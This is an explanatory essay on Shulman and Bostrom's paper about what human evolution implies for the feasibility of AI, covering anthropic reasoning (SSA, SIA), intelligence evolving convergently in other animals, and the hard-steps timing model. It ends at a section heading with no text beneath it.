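# Shulman and Bostrom's "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?": what human evolution can show about the feasibility of AI

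## What is the evolutionary argument for AI, and why does our own existence not settle it?

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce human-level AI. Human-level AI means systems that do at least as well as people at nearly every kind of thinking. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identified a gap in this reasoning. Any creature able to ask how intelligence arose will find that it arose on its own planet, however unlikely that was. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence that AI is feasible than it seems, and most of the paper examines how much of the argument still holds after correcting for this.

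### Where the paper came from

Carl Shulman was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worked on the long-term risks of AI, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. Many of the paper's ideas appear in the slides for an earlier talk by Shulman, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* He divided the evidence about when AI might arrive into evidence about how good researchers are at solving AI problems and evidence about how many problems there are and how hard they are. For the second kind, we have a single worked example, the evolution of life on Earth.

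Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper for a symposium that grew out of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers. He gave the plenary talk at a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, on the "singularity", the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines in a runaway process. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls agreeing with Chalmers at a conference party that the talk would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The commentaries filled two issues. Awret, the guest editor, listed Shulman and Bostrom's paper in the first, but it came out in the second, volume 19, numbers 7–8.

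### Moravec's aeroplanes and Chalmers's two premises

The argument was decades old by then. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI researchers with the people who tried to build the first aeroplanes. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and Moravec thought the intelligent animals on Earth should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He also noted that an underpowered aircraft is very hard to design, whereas almost anything will fly with a strong enough engine. Similarly, he blamed much of AI's disappointing record on computers about a million times weaker than an intelligent nervous system.

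Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a later version of the essay, generalizes the comparison. It argues that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature, so designing the equal of something that did evolve is "not an impossibly difficult task".

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the argument in two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and he allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop might intervene. He noted that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, followed a history too complex for us ever to duplicate, or "needed an enormous amount of luck". To make such objections explicit, he added the words "mechanically and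 nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky must then deny the first premise, which Chalmers still considered plausible.

Extraordinary luck is rare, so anyone who explains an event by it ordinarily needs to give a reason. Shulman and Bostrom object that the origin of one's own species is an exception. Chalmers took this point seriously in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the symposium's 26 contributions.

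### Two versions of the argument

Neither Moravec's comparison nor Chalmers's premises settle whether engineers would copy evolution's method or find one of their own. Shulman and Bostrom separate the two possibilities, because they call for different evidence. What they call the argument from problem difficulty leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
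3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, then engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult.
4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably manage it before too long.

The conclusion of the evolutionary argument is that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. This depends on the claim that a search through the space of possible algorithms can find, without too much trouble, one that yields human-level intelligence on hardware we could build. How hard that search would be depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether small improvements lead steadily towards intelligence or run into dead ends.

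The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection. Such a program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and varies those to make the next generation. This version of the argument keeps the first two premises above but replaces the other two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced our intelligence. If so, running genetic algorithms should produce some of what evolution produced, including human-level intelligence. The weak point is the amount of computing required, which Shulman and Bostrom estimated was far beyond any machine they could foresee unless engineers found ways to reduce it greatly.

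Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on this directly. If evolution reliably produces intelligence only across a vast number of planets, then a programmer who faithfully re-ran the history of one planet should expect to fail, and would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to be confident of success. The argument from problem difficulty depends on the assumption less directly but just as much, since a problem that evolution solved by a freak accident might be arbitrarily hard.

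### From evolution to engineers

Even if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, it does not automatically follow that engineers will find it manageable, because the two search in different ways. In his talk, Shulman said that evolution has enormous populations and many generations, with random mutation exploring small changes to what already exists, while humans have theory, planning and foresight but far less time and fewer resources. He reasoned that if intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the difficulty a problem posed for evolution is an upper bound on the difficulty it poses for us. He added that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem.

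His examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation were fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. These show that engineers can do things evolution cannot. They give less support to the premise in question, which concerns a task that evolution had completed and engineers, when he spoke, had not. Foresight might help a great deal in designing a reactor without helping much in designing a mind.

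Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat the step as an assumption that needs its own support. Someone might be optimistic about the growth of human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers' ability to find new tricks, but the grounds for that optimism have to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Otherwise the argument would assume what it is supposed to prove. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether the optimism is justified.

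The evolutionary argument is superfluous for anyone confident enough in AI researchers to expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution. To such a person, it doesn't matter whether intelligence was easy to evolve. The argument can therefore only move people in the middle, who trust engineers to match what evolution did without extreme luck but don't expect them to go much further.

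*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a short early response to Moravec from the files of John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. Its author saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would suffice for human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. Yet the author also believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. On that view, AI lacks ideas, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence without ideas gives little indication of when people will have the ones they need.

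### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

What "non-hard" means becomes clear from two hypotheses that Shulman and Bostrom set against each other. Under Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to find, so that a smooth path of small improvements runs from the most primitive nervous systems up to brains like ours. Most planets with life go on to evolve human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no such path leads to human-level performance. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only about 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever gets there. (The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.)

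These hypotheses are the ends of a range, and intelligence might fall between them, evolving on, say, one living planet in a million. Each hypothesis also combines a claim about algorithms with a claim about planets. The rarity of intelligence would suggest that AI is hard to build if few designs for intelligence work, but not if the only reason for it were that most planets have the wrong geology.

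We can't decide between the hypotheses by measuring how powerful evolution has been on Earth. Biologists can estimate population sizes and numbers of generations, calculate theoretical speed limits on natural selection, and infer past rates of change from genomes. Shulman and Bostrom mention Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, which Baum used to argue that evolution cannot have produced us by brute force, trying out possible genomes one after another. These figures all describe one planet. If intelligence evolved here by luck and failed to evolve on an immense number of other living planets, the search that produced us included those planets too, and a count of Earth's creatures leaves out nearly all of it.

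We can't learn whether Hard Intelligence or Non-hard Intelligence is true from the fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth. Civilisations are common if Non-hard Intelligence is true and extremely rare if Hard Intelligence is true, but in both cases the members of every civilisation will find that evolution produced their ancestors, because planets where evolution failed have nobody to report the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence comes only from places where someone exists to collect it. A telephone poll that asks people whether they own a telephone has the same defect, since everyone it reaches will say yes, whatever share of the population owns one.

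In terms of probability, evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made the evidence more likely. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true).

A civilisation has a 100% chance of finding intelligence in its own planet's past, whether Non-hard Intelligence or Hard Intelligence is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so this finding doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

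### The contrast with sonar

Unlike intelligence, most products of evolution did not have to exist for us to be here to observe them. Shulman's example in his talk was echolocation, the natural sonar bats use to find their way. A naive engineer might notice that sonar and intelligence both evolved on Earth and suppose that they are about equally difficult. This reasoning works for sonar, because if it had been very hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it. It fails for intelligence, because we would have found intelligence on our planet however hard it was to evolve.

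Shulman and Bostrom use a numerical example to show how much a single observation can teach us. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers relevantly like us. You then learn that it occurs on Earth. This was a hundred times more likely under the second hypothesis, so you should now consider that hypothesis a hundred times as probable as the first.

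Flight belongs with sonar here, and that is a problem for Moravec's comparison. His rule was that we should not expect to find in nature anything too difficult for us to build. This is reasonable for wings, because a world without birds could still have had people in it wondering whether flight was possible. It breaks down for human intelligence, which we would find in nature at any level of difficulty. (Moravec also pointed to clever animals outside our own line of descent, such as octopuses and crows, and our existence did not guarantee those.)

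The ratio of 1 comes from comparing what a typical civilisation would see under each hypothesis, without considering how many civilisations there would be. This reasoning is in the spirit of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Philosophers who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) think the number matters, so they take our existence as evidence for Non-hard Intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA, combined with details of the evolutionary record, gives a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support. They doubt that computers will soon be able to repeat evolution, and they leave the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do to be defended on other grounds.

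Shulman and Bostrom made a stronger claim in the abstract of an earlier version, where they wrote that a probabilistic form of the evolutionary argument "emerges largely intact" after the necessary corrections. In the published abstract, they claim only that one objection, from selection effects, can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on how philosophers resolve disputed questions about observer selection, and they add that "other challenges" to the argument remain.

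## What do the two main theories of observer selection say about how hard intelligence is to evolve?

Philosophers have not settled what you can infer from the fact that you exist, and the answer determines whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom apply the two most widely held answers to the hypotheses of Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. One answer leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, and the other multiplies them by about 10^1000.

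The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count as ones you could have been. That class could be all humans, all intelligent beings or only creatures with your exact memories, and SSA does not specify which. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further rule that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Shulman and Bostrom apply it together with SSA and call the combination SIA for short.

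### The coin toss

In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a room, numbered from 1 upwards, and cannot see or speak to anyone else. You know how the experiment works, and you find that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

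Someone who accepts SSA, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class, starts with a 50% probability of heads, because before people learn their room numbers they are all in the same position whichever way the coin fell. Learning that their number is low then favours heads, since everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101, or about 99%.

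Under SIA, tails is already a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, since it would put a hundred times as many people in your position. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at 50%. You can also get this answer more quickly, because ten people find themselves in the first ten rooms however the coin falls. In general, an SIA user takes the ordinary probability of each possible world, multiplies it by the number of observers there whose situation is indistinguishable from their own, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

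In his talk, Shulman compared SIA's reasoning to a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory on heads, or a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. SIA treats existing as similar to getting the call. One objection to the comparison is that people who get no call still exist and can notice that they weren't called, whereas a world with fewer people contains no one who missed out on existing.

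The choice of reference class strongly affects the results of SSA but not those of SIA. Suppose God also creates 9,990 angels, whichever way the coin falls, and you include angels in your class. The people in the first ten rooms are then ten observers out of 10,000 if the coin landed heads, and ten out of 10,990 if it landed tails. These fractions are nearly equal, so SSA now gives heads a probability of only 52%. SIA also multiplies each world's probability by its population, which cancels the denominators and leaves both worlds with an equal weight of ten. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the general algebra. If C is the number of observers in the class and D the number who share your evidence, SIA multiplies a hypothesis's probability by C and SSA multiplies it by D/C. The product is D for any class that includes everyone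 who shares your evidence.

### From rooms to planets

If the reference class is humans, or evolved intelligent beings, all its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. SSA therefore leaves the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence unchanged. This is a precise version of the objection that our existence proves little about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

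This result needs two conditions. One is that the universe must be big enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even if Hard Intelligence is true. Neal estimates that the observable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. If each had a living planet and nothing existed beyond them, the chance of intelligence evolving anywhere under Hard Intelligence would be about 1 in 10^978, and our existence would all but refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis remains plausible only if there are something like 10^1000 living planets or more, which is possible, since some cosmological theories imply an infinite universe.

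The stalemate also depends on assuming that the reference class excludes other animals. Under Hard Intelligence, almost every animal lives on a planet that never develops a civilisation, so a randomly chosen animal is about 10^1000 times less likely to be human than under Non-hard Intelligence. If the class included all animals, SSA would favour Non-hard Intelligence about as heavily as SIA does.

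An SIA user considering evolution is like the person who hasn't yet seen their room number. If Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence start out equally likely, Non-hard Intelligence becomes about 10^1000 times as likely, because it would put about 10^1000 times as many observers in our position. Even if ordinary evidence had made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 against it. Shulman and Bostrom say an SIA user should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

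Only a discovery like the low room number would cancel this. Suppose that, if Hard Intelligence is true, human-level brains require a single freak mutation that occurs on 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, and that geneticists find this mutation in our ancestry. About the same number of civilisations could make that discovery under either hypothesis, so the odds would return to even.

### How easy can intelligence be?

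SIA favors hypotheses on which more observers have our observations, including that we arrived late and that we see no sign of other civilizations. So an SIA user need not think intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible.

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually arose quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arose as late as ours. Taken alone, our late appearance favours an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and appears fairly reliably, though not on every planet with life.

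The empty sky also seems to be evidence that intelligence does not evolve very easily. If civilisations were common, one of them might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or made itself visible, and then nobody would have our observations. Some combination of barriers, which the economist Robin Hanson named the Great Filter, must have prevented this. Barriers that stop intelligence from evolving make observers like us rare, so SIA favours later barriers, which allow such observers to be common. Interstellar travel might be impossible, for example, or civilisations might nearly always destroy themselves first. Under SIA, even someone who starts with only 0.1% confidence in late barriers should end up thinking them much more likely than early ones. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the clash between SIA and the silent sky as "an SIA-fueled version of the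 Fermi paradox", which SIA's proponents can resolve only with some mechanism that suppresses observers.

Late barriers are a problem for the wider argument about AI. Shulman and Bostrom report the researcher Katja Grace's point that advanced AI ought to be good at overcoming obstacles to interstellar travel. If SIA makes it likely that nobody overcomes these obstacles, it should also make us less confident that anyone builds AI powerful enough to do so.

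Neal worked out the trade-off in a simple model. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes, which rises with the ease of evolving intelligence anywhere. Let f measure how readily species spread or make themselves known, and let V measure how much opportunity there has been for them to affect us. The expected number of interfering species is fpV, and the chance that you exist undisturbed is

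p × exp(−fpV).

The chance that you exist is greatest when fpV = 1, which is when we should expect about one species to have interfered. If intelligence evolves more easily than that, our situation becomes less likely. The limit also moderates conclusions about any single step in evolution. In Neal's example, the average estimate for one such step is 0.111 before he takes our existence into account. It rises to 0.137 if species can never interfere, and stays at 0.111 in the case with the most scope for interference. None of this supports Hard Intelligence, because when p is that small the exponential term is practically 1 and the chance that you exist falls in proportion to p.

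The reasoning so far has assumed that the old planet and the empty sky are features of basic physical reality, but Bostrom's simulation argument casts doubt on that. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, simulated beings with our observations could vastly outnumber the beings on physical planets who have them. Doubting the argument's assumptions is ordinarily a reasonable reply, but it isn't enough for someone who uses SIA, because the huge simulated populations turn even a small initial credence in those assumptions into near certainty.

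The number of observers like us then depends mainly on how much computing the simulators do. A single civilisation that spreads through a galaxy can use all the galaxy's resources, so further civilisations would add few observers. Neal estimates that a species expanding at 1% of the speed of light would reach most of our galaxy in around 10 million years. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, because a galaxy with a handful of civilisations could contain about as many simulated people as one with a civilisation around every star. SIA still excludes Hard Intelligence, because intelligence can't be so rare that most of the usable resources go unused. The argument now relies very little on the evolutionary record. Shulman and Bostrom add that the simulation hypothesis, combined with SIA, directly supports the feasibility of AI, since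 advanced AI would make it easier to create such populations.

### Is this too much to infer from existing?

In his talk, Shulman called the case from SIA "almost an a priori argument" that outweighs most starting opinions almost regardless of the data. He also acknowledged that SIA requires "much counterintuitive bullet-biting".

Bostrom's standard example is the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories are otherwise equally plausible, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as likely as the second. Almost no experiment could change this philosopher's mind, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is surely greater than one in a trillion. SIA favors Non-hard Intelligence by the same reasoning, and by a factor far larger than a trillion.

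SIA has a further problem with infinite universes. If you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1 (Shulman and Bostrom cite Bostrom and Ćirković 2003 on this point). The 10^1000 calculation is also in doubt, because in an infinite universe both hypotheses can yield infinitely many observers like us, and the ratio of two infinities is undefined. An SIA user needs another rule, such as comparing observers per unit of space, to recover the factor.

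A commenter in *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, an online discussion of the paper's draft, thought the lesson was "not to mess about idly with infinity" and saw no flaw in SIA. Neal also sets infinity aside for the time being, because he doubts that the difference between a vast universe and an infinite one matters to questions about our own surroundings. That is a sensible working rule, but it sets aside a possibility that Neal himself says most current cosmological theories favour.

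Neal has a better answer to the charge of presumption. He distinguishes theories that give the universe different sizes from theories that give it the same size but different densities of observers. He finds no clear answer in the first case, but he thinks SIA gives the right result in the second, which includes the choice between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence.

Neal's test imagines that a dozen or so intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever happens on the planets nearby. He used it to assess a theory about where Earth-like planets can form, but it also applies here. The beings in our sun would see a civilisation on Earth. They would have existed whether or not intelligence evolved here, so for them this is ordinary evidence, and it favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000. If we talked to them and pooled our information, it would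 be strange for us to keep disagreeing with them.

A defender of SSA could restore agreement by putting the star-beings and ourselves in one reference class. With a factor this large, doing so concedes the point, because under Hard Intelligence planet-dwellers would be a vanishingly small share of the class, and finding yourself among them would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. What SSA implies about the evolution of brains would then depend on whether anything lives in the sun. Nothing does as far as we know, and a critic may doubt that imagining such observers can give us evidence we lack. Neal allows that some unease may remain when the factor is a trillion or more.

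Another defence of SIA is that rejecting it has worse consequences. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024) argues that anyone who rejects it must accept the doomsday argument, the inference that humanity will probably end soon because we would otherwise be surprisingly early. You are among the first 100 billion people. That is certain if only 100 billion people ever live, but a one-in-a-million chance if 100 quadrillion do, so your position favours the smaller total by a million to one. If a bomb were set to destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 came up 47, and there were few other dangers, the same reasoning would lead you to expect a 47. SIA avoids this because it favours the larger total by exactly a million to one before your position is taken into account.

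Bostrom and Ćirković had argued that one can consistently reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. One way to try is to exclude future people from the reference class, but the *Synthese* paper dismisses this as ignoring straightforward probabilistic reasoning. Even if the paper is right, its argument supports SIA more than it supports what SIA implies about evolution. SIA restores the ordinary probabilities in the doomsday case by canceling a strange inference, but the evolution case has no such inference, and there SIA shifts the ordinary probabilities by a factor of 10^1000.

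Chalmers was "fairly sympathetic" to SIA here, because there will be many more intelligent beings if intelligence evolves easily. He didn't discuss the presumptuous philosopher, and he didn't rely heavily on SIA. Someone fully convinced of SIA would have little reason to worry about observer effects in this case. Chalmers thought that these effects, along with worries about the complexity of evolution, still raised enough doubt to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument that we could emulate a human brain.

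### Doing without both principles

Neal would replace SSA and SIA with full non-indexical conditioning, which takes account of everything you know, including irrelevant details such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. You condition on the fact that someone with these memories exists, but not on the fact that this person is you. If each civilisation has a tiny chance ε of producing such a person, the probability that N civilisations produce one is about Nε. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many civilisations, so it gets the same boost as under SIA, without the need for a reference class.

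The match with SIA fails once the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of you. Neal estimates that about 10 to the power of 30 billion sets of human memories are possible, so duplicates are unlikely even in a universe vastly bigger than the 10^1000 living planets that Hard Intelligence requires. But in an infinite universe, someone with your memories is certain to exist under either hypothesis, so the odds between the two hypotheses do not change.

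Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also consider Neal's method presumptuous. In their example Alice, who might have spent her whole life in a jail cell, can use it to become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand, merely because she exists. They also account for the chance that Alice, out of all M observers, is the one whose evidence we examine. The chance that she exists is proportional to M and the chance of selecting her is 1/M, so M cancels, leaving the probability that at least one observer exists somewhere. On this approach our existence is very strong evidence against Hard Intelligence if the universe is about the size of the part we can see, and no evidence if it contains far more than 10^1000 living planets.

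Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Hard Intelligence seems to be a difficult case for that claim. The question is what share of living planets produce intelligence, so a large enough class would seem to include the creatures on planets that never do. If it includes them, M no longer cancels, and the result again favors Non-hard Intelligence, as it did for SSA when the class included fish.

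Even if we set aside the principles and simply update on our information, we have to decide what that information is. If it is that someone with your memories exists, we are using Neal's method. If it is that a random draw from the planets with civilisations picked the Earth, we are using the version of SSA from Shulman's talk, which samples planets instead of people. Such a draw can't show how rare civilisations are, but it can be informative about features of the Earth that a civilisation did not need, such as its clever octopuses, and about how long each stage of evolution took.

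## What can the history of life still show?

Our existence did not guarantee that clever animals would evolve on other branches of the tree of life, or that our own evolution would take any particular length of time. For someone who reasons by SSA, those animals and that timing provide most of the remaining evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

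### Clever animals on other branches

Suppose turning a simple worm into something as clever as a crow takes a one-in-a-million accident. Every civilisation would still have one such accident in its past, but hardly any would find a second in a separate lineage. A second case on Earth is therefore good evidence that no such accident was needed.

Intelligent behaviour has evolved in several lineages on Earth besides our own. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into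 a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in a mirror.

Our credence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our credences in each way it could be hard, so ruling some of them out should lower the total. How far it falls depends on where we expected the difficulty to be. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently of our own lineage, which should lower the total much more for someone who thought those abilities were the main barrier than for someone who suspected language or the first neurons.

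### Luck that all these animals share

Convergent evolution can't reveal luck that came before the lineages separated. Some of that luck, such as favourable geology or a lack of meteor impacts, doesn't matter to engineers. The origin of neurons is more of a worry. Shulman and Bostrom believed that nervous systems evolved only once. If so, nervous systems might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

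The common ancestor may also have passed on a less visible mechanism that every clever animal needs. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor of those animals already had. A hidden mechanism like this for intelligence might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

Neurons might have evolved separately in comb jellies, which are gelatinous sea animals. Sponges have no neurons, so if comb jellies split from all other animals before sponges did, either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them. Biologists have argued about the order for two decades, and according to *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, no end is in sight. The arrangement of genes on chromosomes seemed to support the view that comb jellies split off first, but *Sponges, ctenophores, and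 the statistical significance of syntenies* questions that evidence.

Comb-jelly nerves are unusual. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* describes a nerve net whose cells are fused together, and many signalling molecules that no other animals have. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, present these nets as a convergent solution to coordinating tissue. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* is more cautious and says it is unclear whether comb-jelly neurons share an origin with ours. A second origin would suggest that neurons are not very hard to evolve. It would be weaker evidence about how hard brains are to evolve, because comb jellies have no central nervous system and perhaps only some kinds of neuron can form one.

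The evidence about birds has become clearer since 2012. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited similar brain circuits from a common ancestor, and this view dominated for decades. If he was right, the intelligence of crows evolved less independently of mammals than it seems. Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that the circuits evolved separately, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits looked very similar, but in birds and mammals they formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the embryo.

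Birds and mammals still share some of this machinery. Their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, are similar, and mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that guide the development of these regions. Most of the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, evolved in new ways in each lineage, according to Ikerbasque, a Basque research body. So such circuits seem fairly easy to evolve from a lizard-like animal of 320 million years ago. It is still unknown how much luck it took to evolve that animal's brain.

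### Why is there only one human-level species?

Crow or octopus brains might work in ways that don't extend to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods of little use for anything else. This is a little less worrying for crows, because birds and mammals have similar brain circuits, but it remains a concern for octopuses, whose brains look nothing like ours.

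We also know of no second species that reached the human level, but this may be only weak evidence about how hard the last stretch was. If it were easy, we might expect several such species, unless the first to get there prevents the others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and become the dominant tool-users, very quickly by evolutionary standards. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, describe this as pulling up the ladder. They give the Neanderthals as a possible example, though researchers dispute whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If the first species usually blocks the others, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, whether the last stretch was easy or hard.

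In his talk, Shulman listed three possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. That ancestor may, by luck, have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Or there may be a hard step between clever animals and people, a possibility that the timing of evolution can help assess.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

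In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence typically takes to evolve with how long a planet like ours remains habitable. Biology determines the first and the star mostly determines the second, so we have no reason to expect them to be similar. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates this with radioactive half-lives, which are unrelated to the length of Earth's year. Of about 3,000 known half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year.

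The typical time for intelligence to evolve is therefore probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in the Earth's history. But it took about 4.5 billion years, and the brightening sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another 1.1 billion. If the typical time is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence. The few that do must produce it while they are still habitable, so their inhabitants will see a history like ours. Carter concluded from this that intelligence is rare.

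This is evidence against Non-hard Intelligence, and it is one reason why support for the evolutionary argument is mixed under SSA. Its strength depends on Carter's starting assumption that the typical time could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Anyone with biological reasons to expect a few billion years would not change their view much. Brewer and colleagues consider our lateness only weak evidence that life rarely develops into intelligence, though they think the point holds whether intelligence is defined narrowly or broadly.

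### Five locks in an hour

Robin Hanson used lock-picking to show what we can learn from the timing of steps in such a history. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one success, the times from shortest to longest were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks, but you can't tell the other three apart. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical success. Its chance of opening is tiny but practically the same in every minute of the hour, so if it opens, you can't infer its difficulty from the time it took.

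A hard step is the evolutionary equivalent of such a lock, a transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that once a step becomes possible it has a small constant chance per unit of time, λ₁ for the first step and so on up to λₙ. The chance of completing them all by time t is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

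The factor tⁿ is there because each step can happen at any moment up to t, and dividing by n! keeps only the cases where the steps happen in the right order. To find what share of the planets that succeed within a window T have done so by time t, we divide this expression by the same expression for T. The λs and the n! cancel, leaving

(t/T)ⁿ.

For the Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion.

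| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets finished by 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 21.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

Hanson's own figure for seven steps was 21%, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight. This limit is slightly stricter than the numbers justify. The table gives the chance of finishing this early or earlier, but to compare hypotheses we need the chance of finishing at about this time. That chance is highest for four or five steps. It is only about seven times lower with 20 steps than with five, but about 50 million times lower with 100. The evidence is therefore overwhelming against hundreds of steps but moderate against 20.

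The limit also depends on how much longer the Earth will remain habitable. Carter first assumed a habitable period of about 10 billion years and allowed for only one or two hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he assumed that about a billion years remained and proposed more steps. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion years as an upper bound, because some other event might have ended complex life sooner. If only 100 million years remained, 11% of the planets that completed a hundred hard steps would have done so at least as early as Earth did, and the argument against so many steps would fail.

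Because the λs cancel, the formula limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was. A single step that succeeds on 1 in 10^1000 planets fits the Earth's timing as well as one that succeeds on 1 in 100. So Hard Intelligence is compatible with everything in the table, as long as the difficulty lies in a few steps.

A reader of the paper's draft asked why a limit on the number of hard steps should suggest that intelligence is easy to produce. Shulman replied that one might have expected hundreds of hard innovations, such as in the design of brains, and that the timing rules out almost all of those possibilities. With fewer hard innovations, engineers would also have fewer to reproduce. This is a good reply to someone who expected the difficulty to be spread over many steps, but not to someone who expected one enormous obstacle.

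### The last six million years

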